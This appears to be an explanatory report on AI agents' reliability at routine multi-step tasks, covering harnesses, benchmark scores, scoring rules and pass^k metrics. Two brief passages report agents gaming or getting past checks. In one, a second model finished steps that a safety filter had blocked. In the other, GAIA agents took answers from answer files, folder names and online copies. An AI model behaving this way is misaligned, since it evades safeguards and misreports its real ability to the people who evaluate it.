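# Why AI agents still fail at routine multi-step tasks such as booking travel, and what this says about reliability

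## What an agent has to do to book a trip

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a website, editing a file or sending an email, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now sell agents for programming, office work and personal errands, and the best of the underlying models do research mathematics. Yet these agents still fail fairly often at errands that most adults find easy, such as booking travel. Researchers have proposed half a dozen explanations, from errors that accumulate over a long task to websites that block agents. How much a traveller or an employer can safely delegate to an agent depends on which explanations are correct.

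### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers put it in a loop. The model receives the request and a list of tools, writes out some reasoning, and names an action. Ordinary software performs the action and passes back the result. The model then picks the next action, and so on until it stops. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces this cycle of thought, action and observation to a 2023 design called ReAct and says that it still underlies most agents.

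Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools, the instructions, the memory and the limit on the number of steps. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. The harness can greatly affect the result. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes running the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, through the same set of puzzle games in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at best in the harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, in the one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Whether a model can run errands therefore depends on the harness as well.

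An agent can use other people's software through a program interface (an API) or through the screen. An API is a fixed set of commands that a company publishes so that other programs can use its service. An airline's API might accept a message with two airports and a date and return a list of flights with prices. When an agent works through the screen, it uses the same pages a person would. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with clicks, typing or scrolling, and the harness carries these out and sends a new screenshot. A sample reply in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation consists of a left click at the coordinates 512, 742 and a request for another screenshot.

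An agent can reach more services through the screen than through program interfaces, because the screen works with nearly anything a person can use. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI designed Astra to move across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs so that developers need not build a connection to each one. But using the screen takes much more computation. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, think program interfaces are more practical for high-volume office work in the near term, though they work at Zapier, which sells connections between business applications and so has an interest in that conclusion. Some harnesses, such as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), combine the two approaches by giving the agent a mouse and keyboard and also letting it type commands directly to the operating system.

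### Twenty-five steps to Lisbon

Suppose someone tells an agent connected to their email, calendar and payment card, "Book me a trip to a two-day meeting in Lisbon, not too expensive." A good human assistant would take roughly the steps below. A *lookup* is finding a fact that already exists somewhere, a *judgement* is a small choice with no single right answer, and a *commitment* is an action that costs money or is embarrassing to undo.

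| | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the meeting in the calendar and note the dates | lookup |
| 2 | Find the invitation and read off the venue and the hours | lookup |
| 3 | Check later messages for a change of date or place | lookup |
| 4 | Decide whether to fly the evening before or the same morning | judgement |
| 5 | Decide how soon after the last session a flight home is safe | judgement |
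| 6 | Find the employer's travel rules, or what earlier trips cost | lookup |
| 7 | Turn "not too expensive" into a figure | judgement |
| 8 | Find the traveller's name as the passport has it, and the expiry date | lookup |
| 9 | Search for flights out | lookup |
| 10 | Search for flights home | lookup |
| 11 | Find the full price of the likely ones, with a bag | lookup |
| 12 | Weigh a cheap flight with a change against a dearer direct one | judgement |
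| 13 | Search for hotels near the venue for the right nights | lookup |
| 14 | Read the hotels' cancellation terms and local taxes | lookup |
| 15 | Choose a hotel, trading distance against price | judgement |
| 16 | Add everything up and, if it comes to too much, decide what to give up | judgement |
| 17 | Decide whether to show the traveller the plan before paying | judgement |
| 18 | Accept or refuse the airline's extras | judgement |
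| 19 | Enter the passenger's details and pay for the flights | commitment |
| 20 | Check that the airline has really issued a ticket | lookup |
| 21 | Book the hotel | commitment |
| 22 | Check the name and the nights on the hotel's confirmation | lookup |
| 23 | Choose a way of getting from the airport to the hotel | judgement |
| 24 | Tell the organiser when the traveller will arrive | commitment |
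| 25 | Decide what the traveller needs in the calendar, and enter it in the right time zone | judgement |

That makes twelve lookups, ten judgements and three commitments, though another assistant would divide the steps differently. The request supplied only a city, a length and one vague wish. The rest of the information is in an inbox, a policy document or a passport, or is known only to the traveller. The steps also depend on each other. If the organiser moved the meeting by a day and the agent skips step 3, it can do the other 24 steps perfectly and still send the traveller to Lisbon on the wrong date. What the agent learns at step 14 determines how much a mistake at step 21 will cost.

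Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies, told Mills (2026) that a trip to New York is no good if it ends in Philadelphia or is booked for the wrong day or hour. Mills's article, *Seeking Value*, appeared in Newsweek as part of a series presented by the consultancy Cognizant. A Cognizant executive added that the AI can recommend but "the system of record has to commit", meaning that the trip exists only once the airline's or hotel's own database holds it. Step 20 is there for that reason. Anthropic uses the same case to explain testing. When an agent says it has booked a flight, the tester should check the database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's statement.

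Some harnesses handle commitments specially. With Google's *Computer use* tool, the model's proposed click can come with a flag that requires the user's approval before the harness carries it out. This helps with step 19 but not with step 3, where the agent commits to nothing and the damage comes from a message it never opened.

Each step in the table also consists of several actions. Setting a date on an airline's website may take one click to open the calendar, two more to reach the right month, another to choose the day and a screenshot to check the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

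Here, *routine* describes tasks like the Lisbon trip. A competent adult finds them easy. They involve many small decisions and little expert knowledge, but mistakes have real consequences, such as a lost fare or a missed meeting. They are also low-status work that people put off or pass to somebody junior. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists online forms and calendars under "tedious tasks", and its demonstrations include making an appointment at the DMV, the American driving-licence office, and searching for a pediatrician.

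A routine task can be long and can vary each time. One of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* is an expenses claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement website, find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find a missing employee detail in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should say. The task also includes an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. None of this takes a degree, and plenty of people do it every month.

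### When the trip counts as booked

Suppose a tester checks the Lisbon booking against six requirements: the flight out lands before the first session, the flight home leaves after the last one, the hotel covers the right nights, the total stays under the limit, the ticket matches the passport, and the calendar shows the right times. An agent meets five of them but books a flight home that leaves at three in the afternoon, two hours before the last session ends.

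*Strict completion* counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement, so this agent scores zero. Its *partial score*, the share of requirements it met, is five out of six, or 83%. An agent that missed one of six requirements on every trip would average 83% on partial score and 0% on strict completion.

In tests, agents complete parts of a task far more often than the whole task. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 produced acceptable multi-day itineraries 0.6% of the time in an early test called TravelPlanner, although it satisfied any single constraint far more often. That was in 2024, and the model is long obsolete. But in June 2026 the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, running on Claude Opus 4.8, still fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, while its score with partial credit was 54.8%.

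There are decent reasons to report either number. The average task in that test has about 27 checkpoints, and strict marking alone would give zero both to an agent that got nowhere and to one that missed a final check. Shepard and Salimans give no partial credit, arguing that businesses don't want half-finished workflows. A traveller would mostly agree. But strict marking treats a wrong calendar entry and a wrong flight as equal failures, though only the wrong flight costs the traveller a new ticket. Partial scores can be too generous, because testers often include requirements such as "the agent did not email the wrong people", and an agent that does nothing meets all of them.

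### A puzzle, and why the numbers can't settle it

The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can advance number theory and still get more than half of its office errands wrong. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the launch post, it also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on mathematicians' recent bound of 240. On AutomationBench, Zapier's test of office errands that run across several business applications, it scored 41.4%.

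The scores don't support that reading, because percentages on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. The people who design a benchmark choose how hard it is, and they generally want one that current models fail. Shepard and Salimans say openly that they made any task harder if it came out too easy. They added irrelevant data, decoys with similar names and policy rules that override the obvious choice, and tested which of these gave current models trouble. If they had stopped sooner, Astra would have scored higher and errands would look easier. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, passed 1.5% of the main test but scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks they wrote with explicit instructions.

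The lower half of OpenAI's table includes programming tests as well as errands. Astra got 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, and nobody takes these scores to mean that AI can't program. The scoring rules also vary from row to row. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is a partial score, while its 41.4% on AutomationBench is strict, so the gap is very little evidence of which kind of work goes better. Comparing two scores on the same benchmark can also mislead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% on the ARC puzzle games with an older model's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

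The errand scores are also rising fast. The best model on AutomationBench scored 9.9% in April 2026. By early December, top scores on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations, so a comparison based on September's launch table was out of date within three months.

So the table can't show that errands are harder for AI than mathematics. It's still puzzling, though, that what is hard for AI differs from what is hard for people. Very few people could solve a FrontierMath problem, but nearly any office worker could do one of Shepard and Salimans's example tasks, in which two meetings clash and the worker has to check a spreadsheet for which kind takes priority, relabel the other meeting and tell the team. *OSWorld 2.0* has evidence of the same mismatch from a different set of tasks, where those that people found easy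 often stayed hard for agents. The time people take to do each task would be a fairer common measure than percentages.

To check that the tasks in AutomationBench were solvable, Shepard and Salimans wrote a hint sheet for each one. It gave the commands to use and clues about the details to fill in, but not the details themselves. With the sheets, even small models scored around 80 to 100%, so they had evidently failed because they lacked directions to the right place and the right command, not because they couldn't carry out the actions. This is partly because the designers hid the information on purpose, but information also gets lost in inboxes and shared folders when nobody hides it. For the Lisbon trip, the hint sheet would be a note saying that the organiser has written twice and that the travel rules are in the shared folder. A good assistant would have checked the inbox and the folder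 without the note.

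## Which everyday tasks agents now finish, and which they do not

Agents now finish nearly all short tasks in web pages and desktop programs when everything they need is already available. They do much worse on tasks that span several applications and require them to find information, although they improved quickly at these too during 2026.

### Short tasks on a screen

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had an average score of 98% in December 2026 on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wrote the tasks in an attempt to build a hard benchmark. Each task gives the agent a short brief and some files to edit. The agent sees only screenshots and can only click, scroll and type. It can't read a spreadsheet from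 the page's code, because Office draws much of its interface as a picture. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

That score includes partial credit, but Opus 5.5 still fully completed at least 96% of the tasks. It got full marks on 50 and lost points only on the two that require following a drawn line. The company tried several ways of making the tasks harder and found none that was fair and still separated the top models. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 when it worked in the browser and $0.94 when it could edit the files with code.

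*OSWorld*, released in April 2024 by XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, tests agents on about 360 tasks on a Linux desktop. It is distinguished by its wider range of programs and strict marking. At its release, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. The group relaunched the test in July 2025 with *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, and nearly all recent scores refer to that version.

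Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the best score by a model working from the screen alone as 43.9% in July 2025, 62.9% in October, 72.1% in March 2026 and 86.0% in August, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead. A system that could also write code had reached 90.2% a week earlier. In June, R&D World (2026) gathered similar figures from the labs' own documents, including 85.0% for Fable 5 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

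So agents have passed the level that people reached in 2024, ignoring the change of version. But the median task takes a person only about two minutes and is roughly equivalent to one row of the Lisbon table. Epoch AI, a research group, takes a near-perfect score to mean that a model can carry out "simple, realistic tasks" in common programs. Such a score doesn't show that the model can do 25 of them in the right order while keeping track of what it learned along the way.

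### Tasks that take a person an hour or two

XLANG Lab built *OSWorld 2.0*, the test with the expenses claim, to find out. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes about 48 times as long as the median task in the original. The agents work with ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Each task starts in a fictional user's account that already holds messages, files and records. In ten of the tasks, a message arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do. In six, the agent has to notice that it should ask the user something, and a second language model answers as the user.

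In June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of these tasks, at an average cost of about $72 per attempt. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which passes 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 per attempt.

Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents also failed most of the shorter tasks.

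Errands such as filling in a visa form or choosing a hotel suite are a minority of the test's 108 tasks, so 20.6% is also not a success rate for errands. Research, education and creative production supply more than 40% of the tasks, and 30 tasks involve editing images, sound, video or 3D models. Some tasks, such as rebuilding a machine part in engineering software, are beyond many people who can file an expenses claim.

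### How 78% and 42% can describe the same run

Anthropic published much higher figures for Claude Fable 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) introduced on September 1. On a modified version of the test, Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and a strict completion rate of 41.7%. The two figures are far apart, but simple arithmetic shows that they are consistent.

Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, and on the rest it met about 62% of the requirements on average. The second figure is calculated from the partial score, which is an average over all tasks and counts a finished task as 100%. The finished tasks therefore contribute 41.7 points to the average, and the remaining 36.2 points come from the 58.3% of tasks it didn't finish (36.2 / 58.3 ≈ 62%).

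The agent's misses were concentrated in certain tasks, which is why it passed every checkpoint in 41.7% of tasks. If it had a 77.9% chance of passing each of a task's 27 or so checkpoints, regardless of how it did on the others, it would pass them all in only about one in 850 tasks (0.779^27). Misses often cluster because one early fact affects many of a task's checkpoints, as the date of the meeting does in the Lisbon trip.

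Two agents can therefore have nearly the same partial score but fully complete different shares of the tasks. In June, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

### One model, five scores

Fable 5.1's improvement on the June record is harder to measure because Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra only with Claude scores from the official settings, and its launch table leaves Fable 5.1's entry blank.

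Claude Opus 5, a slightly older Anthropic model, has at least five published scores on the test, which give some idea of how much such changes matter.

| Run of Claude Opus 5 | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, maximum effort, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Benchmark authors, offline tasks only | not given | 70.2% |
| Anthropic, average of five runs | not given | 70.6% |
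| Anthropic, modified tasks and marking | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Leaderboard, maximum effort, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The first and last rows come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the test. Both entries use the same effort setting, and nothing on the leaderboard explains the difference between them. OpenAI published the second row, and the third comes from Steel's annotated list of results. The fourth comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1, as reported by the software company Vellum.

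The strict scores differ by 13 points, more than the gap between Opus 4.8's 20.6% and the lower entry for Opus 5, so changing the test conditions can move a score as much as changing to a new model. The modified version also raised the partial scores of both older models with earlier figures, Opus 5 by about 5 points and Fable 5 by about 7. The same changes probably account for some of Fable 5.1's 77.9%.

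According to Steel, the main risk in comparing scores is mixing releases. XLANG Lab issued one set of tasks in June and another in August, and the second differs in both tasks and marking. This may explain the two leaderboard entries, though that is a guess. OpenAI tested on the August set but kept only the tasks that work offline. Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon and reported 69.2%, a partial score and the best of three runs, whereas Anthropic's 70.6% for Opus 5 was an average of five runs. A best of three is usually higher than an average, so Opus 5's real lead is probably a little larger than the scores suggest.

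The step limit can greatly change how agents compare. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% at 150 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 has 20.3%. At 500 steps their scores are nearly equal, at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 bundled several actions into each step while Opus 4.7 took them one at a time, so the lower limit cut off Opus 4.7 in the middle of its work but hardly affected GPT-5.5.

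The best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 has risen from about 21% in June 2026 to somewhere between 31% and 44%. Reported scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also vary, from 32.0% in Meta's own announcement to 39.3% on the leaderboard. Steel has no OSWorld 2.0 results for December's leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, so the current best score could be higher.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 47.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, only about a third of which depend mainly on graphical software. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September, but that was on the first version of the test. The newer scores are from version 1.1, so the lower numbers don't mean that agents got worse in the autumn.

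### Errands on the web, including travel

Most people would send an agent to the web to arrange a trip, but neither OSWorld test concentrates on it. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does, with 200 tasks on live websites, 38 of them about travel. The researchers recruited 248 people in Britain and the United States to pick out and label tasks from their own browsing histories. The researchers then joined related pieces into longer tasks and added others that they or a language model had written. In one travel task, the agent must plan a visit to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, transport between them, somewhere to stay and somewhere local to eat.

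A language model checked the screenshots against each requirement separately, with about six requirements per task. In April 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 44.5% of tasks and had a partial score of 68.9%. An older automatic judge, which gives one verdict on the whole attempt, passed only 37.0%. To see which judge to trust, Jang and colleagues had people mark 120 of the attempts. The requirement-by-requirement judge agreed with the human markers on 93% of tasks. The older one agreed on 75%, mostly because it failed work that people accepted.

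The 44.5% figure is probably out of date, because Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6. A June test also suggests this. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites, 12 points more than GPT-5.5. The 100 tasks cost $581. Browser Use makes the browser software that the agents used. Its tasks also differ from those in *Odysseys*, so the gap between 44.5% and 80% doesn't measure improvement.

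The best recent evidence on travel is from November. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) built 20 imitation websites for *WebArena-Pro*, including one modelled on Google Flights and another on Airbnb. They control the sites, so an agent can make a booking and a program can check the database for it. The test has 300 strictly marked tasks and allows 50 browser actions for each. One of the simpler tasks is to switch the currency to dollars and find the fastest one-way economy flight from New York to Los Angeles on a given day.

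Two agents shared the top score of 62.3%. One ran GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, and the other ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Of the 26 travel tasks, the Codex agent completed 15 (57.7%) and the Claude agent 13 (50.0%). That is too few tasks to show that travel is harder than anything else, although Kerboua and colleagues conclude that it "remains challenging". At its overall success rate, the Codex agent would have completed only one more travel task.

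Agents have clearer trouble with errands that involve more than one site. The Codex agent completed 67.2% of single-site tasks and 52.1% of those that involve two or more sites. The Claude agent completed 65.7% and 55.2%. The Lisbon trip needs at least an inbox, a calendar, an airline site and a hotel site, so the multi-site figures are the relevant ones.

The harness matters here too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks in a simple research harness and 48.0% in OpenCode, a free harness for programmers. The harness may not explain the whole gap, because the model took in sound and video directly in the first case and worked from transcripts and still frames in the second. But about 18 points is a large difference for the same model, and anyone who judged Gemini by the first score would have badly underestimated it.

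Some designers also tried harder than others to make their tests difficult. Kerboua and colleagues ran a language-model agent on every proposed task and discarded those it solved on the first attempt. This makes the test more informative, but it excludes the easiest errands from the results. They also included 79 tasks that depend on sound or video. Without those, the two best agents complete 64.3% of the remaining tasks.

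### Office errands, from 10% to past 40% in five months

The fastest improvement in 2026 was on AutomationBench, where agents work through program interfaces instead of a screen. The agent can send about 500 kinds of command to 47 simulated applications, but it has to search for the commands it needs. It can't ask questions and has at most 50 steps. Zapier keeps more than 600 tasks secret for scoring, so developers can't train models on the answers.

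In one strictly marked sales task, the agent learns that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp and must record it and tell the right team. There are three customers called Meridian, and the exchange rate and the customer's importance each appear twice in a spreadsheet, with one entry out of date. The rule about whom to tell is in an old email, which says to copy in another team if the customer has a serious complaint open. There is such a complaint, but it is filed under the parent company. The agent passes only if it updates the right record, sends both teams the right amount in dollars and messages nobody else. A careful new employee could perhaps do this in 15 minutes, but may well miss the complaint.

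The best score rose from 9.9% in April 2026 to 41.4% in September, when GPT-6 Astra was released. OpenAI's launch table that month listed Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 18.1%. By early December, Google's models led in five of the six departments. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59% in sales, 65% in finance and 68% in marketing, and tied with Gemini 4 Carbon at 68% in operations. Carbon led in customer support with 46%. GPT-6.2 Astra led in human resources with 43%.

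Those are the best scores in each department, so their average, about 58%, is a rough upper limit on any single model's overall score. Within eight months, the best agents went from failing nine tasks in ten to failing at least four in ten.

Fable 5.1's September score of 31.4% includes tasks that it did not complete alone. When a safety filter stopped it from continuing, Opus 5 took over the blocked steps. This happened in 260 of 657 tasks, or about 40%, so Zapier considers the score not directly comparable with the others.

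The same kind of work looks nearly solved under more lenient marking. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* measures the share of objectives an agent achieves, and Gemini 4 Neon achieves 94%. Its score falls to 79.3% if a task counts only when the agent has also done nothing forbidden, such as emailing the wrong team. Under Zapier's strict marking, no model scores above about 58%. A manager deciding whether to let an agent update customer records unsupervised needs the lowest figure, but one who plans to check the work might reasonably care more about the 94%.

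### How much of "still fail" is true

Agents no longer have significant trouble with short tasks that stay in one or two programs. An agent that gets 50 out of 52 office tasks exactly right doesn't have a general problem with routine work, and its remaining mistakes are the kind a tired person also makes.

In tests from the second half of 2026, the best agents fully completed roughly three-fifths of the tasks on imitation websites, at most about three-fifths of the office errands, and between a third and two-fifths of the workflows that take a person an hour or two. The most recent travel result is 15 tasks completed out of 26. Agents therefore still fail more often than they succeed on the long workflows. They now succeed more often than not on the imitation websites, and probably on office errands too, though even the best agent failed most of those as recently as September.

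It is uncertain how well these results apply to a real trip. The test designers chose tasks that agents find hard, and people's ordinary requests are probably easier on average. But in other ways the tests are a good deal easier than real use. XLANG Lab used its own websites partly to avoid real sites' blocks on automated visitors. The instructions in *Odysseys* average 272 words, with dates, price limits and named sites, whereas the Lisbon request was one sentence. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and it may well depend on the errand. An agent is likely to do better than the scores suggest at renewing a library book, and worse at booking a trip with a vague budget on a busy airline's website.

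People don't complete every task either. They scored 72% on the original OSWorld, where tasks took about two minutes, nothing was hidden and nobody interrupted. A fair comparison would give people the same workflow and mark them just as strictly, and some would forget to check for the second email.

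## The difference between being able and being reliable

The best agents now complete about three-fifths of errands on imitation websites, but a traveller can't tell from that average what will happen on the next trip. An agent with that score might have a three-in-five chance on every errand, or it might always complete some errands and always fail the rest. Testers can find out which by giving the agent each task several times. Attempts at the same task can end differently because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a different choice early on can lead to different actions later.

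### Two agents that average 80%

Researchers use three measures to summarise an agent's repeated attempts at a task. *pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Researchers calculate each measure for each task, then average across tasks.

Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 80%. One is erratic and has an 80% chance of success on every task. The other is patchy and always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks but always fails on the rest.

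| | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

An erratic agent that has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt will succeed eight times in a row only about 17% of the time (0.8^8). A patchy agent that always completes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success rate, but its average chance of eight straight successes is still 80%. In general, if an agent's average success rate (pass@1) is p, its average chance of succeeding k times in a row on a task (pass^k) is at least p^k and at most p.

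The patchy agent is easier to trust once its owner knows which tasks it fails. Suppose it fails on every trip with more than two flights and on no others. If a travel office has 100 trips to book and 20 are of that kind, staff can book those 20 by hand and leave the other 80 to the agent without checking them. The erratic agent will also get about 20 trips wrong, but they could be any of the 100, so somebody has to check them all. Testing is also more informative with the patchy agent, because if it succeeds at a task once, it will keep succeeding at it. The erratic agent has about a one-in-three chance of getting the same task right five times in a row (0.8^5), and it will still fail one time in five afterwards.

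The patchy agent has this advantage only when its weak tasks are known. Until then, someone sending it on a new kind of errand can expect an 80% chance of success, the same as with the other agent. The owner also has to be able to recognise a weak task in advance. Learning that an agent fails whenever the organiser has written twice wouldn't help much, since the traveller would have to read the inbox to check whether that had happened.

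Real agents differ in this way too. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 has a higher pass@1 than Claude Opus 4.6 (68% against 67%) but a lower pass^3 (53% against 58%). *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to express this difference. For the CAR-bench scores at three attempts, that ratio is 0.87 for Opus 4.6 and 0.78 for GPT-5.2. It would be 0.64 for the erratic agent and 1 for the patchy one.

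Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure, or C(c,k) / C(n,k). Say an agent succeeds in four attempts out of five. There are ten possible groups of three attempts, and four of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. All ten groups contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

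A high pass@k is useful when something can pick out the good attempt, as automatic tests often can in programming and a proof checker can in mathematics. Pass@k is less useful for errands, because a traveller whose agent books the Lisbon flights five times pays for five sets of tickets. Even some programming benchmarks now leave it out. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming agents on business software, reports pass^5 instead, on the grounds that engineers care whether an agent works when they ask it to.

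Models that seem nearly interchangeable when judged by their best attempts can differ widely in how consistently they succeed. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites another test, APIFlow-Bench, where the models' scores span only 7 points if one success in five attempts is enough, but 44 points if all five must succeed.

### The customer-service test that introduced pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, introduced pass^k. In its test, the agent works for an online shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has to get the details from the customer, follow a written policy and change the company's database. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent must refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking. When the conversation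 ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was only about 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if each task had always gone the same way. So GPT-4o was better at some tasks than others, and its results also varied when it repeated the same task. Some of that variation came from the simulated customer, who worded things differently in each conversation, as real customers would. Pass^8 in this test therefore doesn't measure the agent's own randomness alone.

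Those results are now out of date, and the airline tasks no longer compare the best models well. GPT-5.1 ranked first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard, which uses a later version of the test, with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many models, chose the test because most models do fairly well on it, which makes it useful for checking whether companies hosting the same model get the same results.

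A harder successor puts the agent in a bank's support team, where it must find the relevant rules in a large, disorganised collection of documents. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page lists a best score of 51.3% in early December, by Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 within a point of it, so even the best agent still fails about half the time. When Claude Opus 4.7 was among the leading models, Sierra put the gap to a perfect score at about 63 points, which implies a best score of about 37%. The two figures may come from different settings, but agents have probably improved a good deal on this kind of work.

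### Twelve ways to measure reliability

pass^k covers only one part of what people mean by a reliable worker. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the rest. The group, based at Princeton, surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and settled on four dimensions with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1.

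| Dimension | Metric | An agent scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | its attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | it uses the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | its attempts take similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | it does as well when tools time out or return errors |
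| Robustness | Environment | it does as well when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Wording | it does as well when the user phrases the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | it succeeds about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | its confidence is near 100% on successes and near 0% on failures |
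| Safety | Compliance | it rarely breaks rules, such as those on refunds |
| Safety | Harm | the rules it does break lead to little damage |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

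They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The researchers used the 165 questions in its validation set. They also used the airline half of τ-bench, but kept only 26 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in an earlier audit. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, leaving only variation from sources such as rounding and server load.

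They then rewrote the requests the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. They also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

The score for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five of five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task also scores 1 if every attempt fails, because the outcome is the same each time.

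The preprint's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted no more than three. The final paper corrects the formula. Consistency scores quoted from the preprint are therefore too low.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the paper's companion website, describes another repair. The agents had three ways to get at the GAIA answers. Each task's folder contained a file with the correct answer, the names of other folders showed that the task came from GAIA, and some agents went straight to copies of the answers online. The researchers removed the answers and the revealing folder names, and blocked the common sites that host copies.

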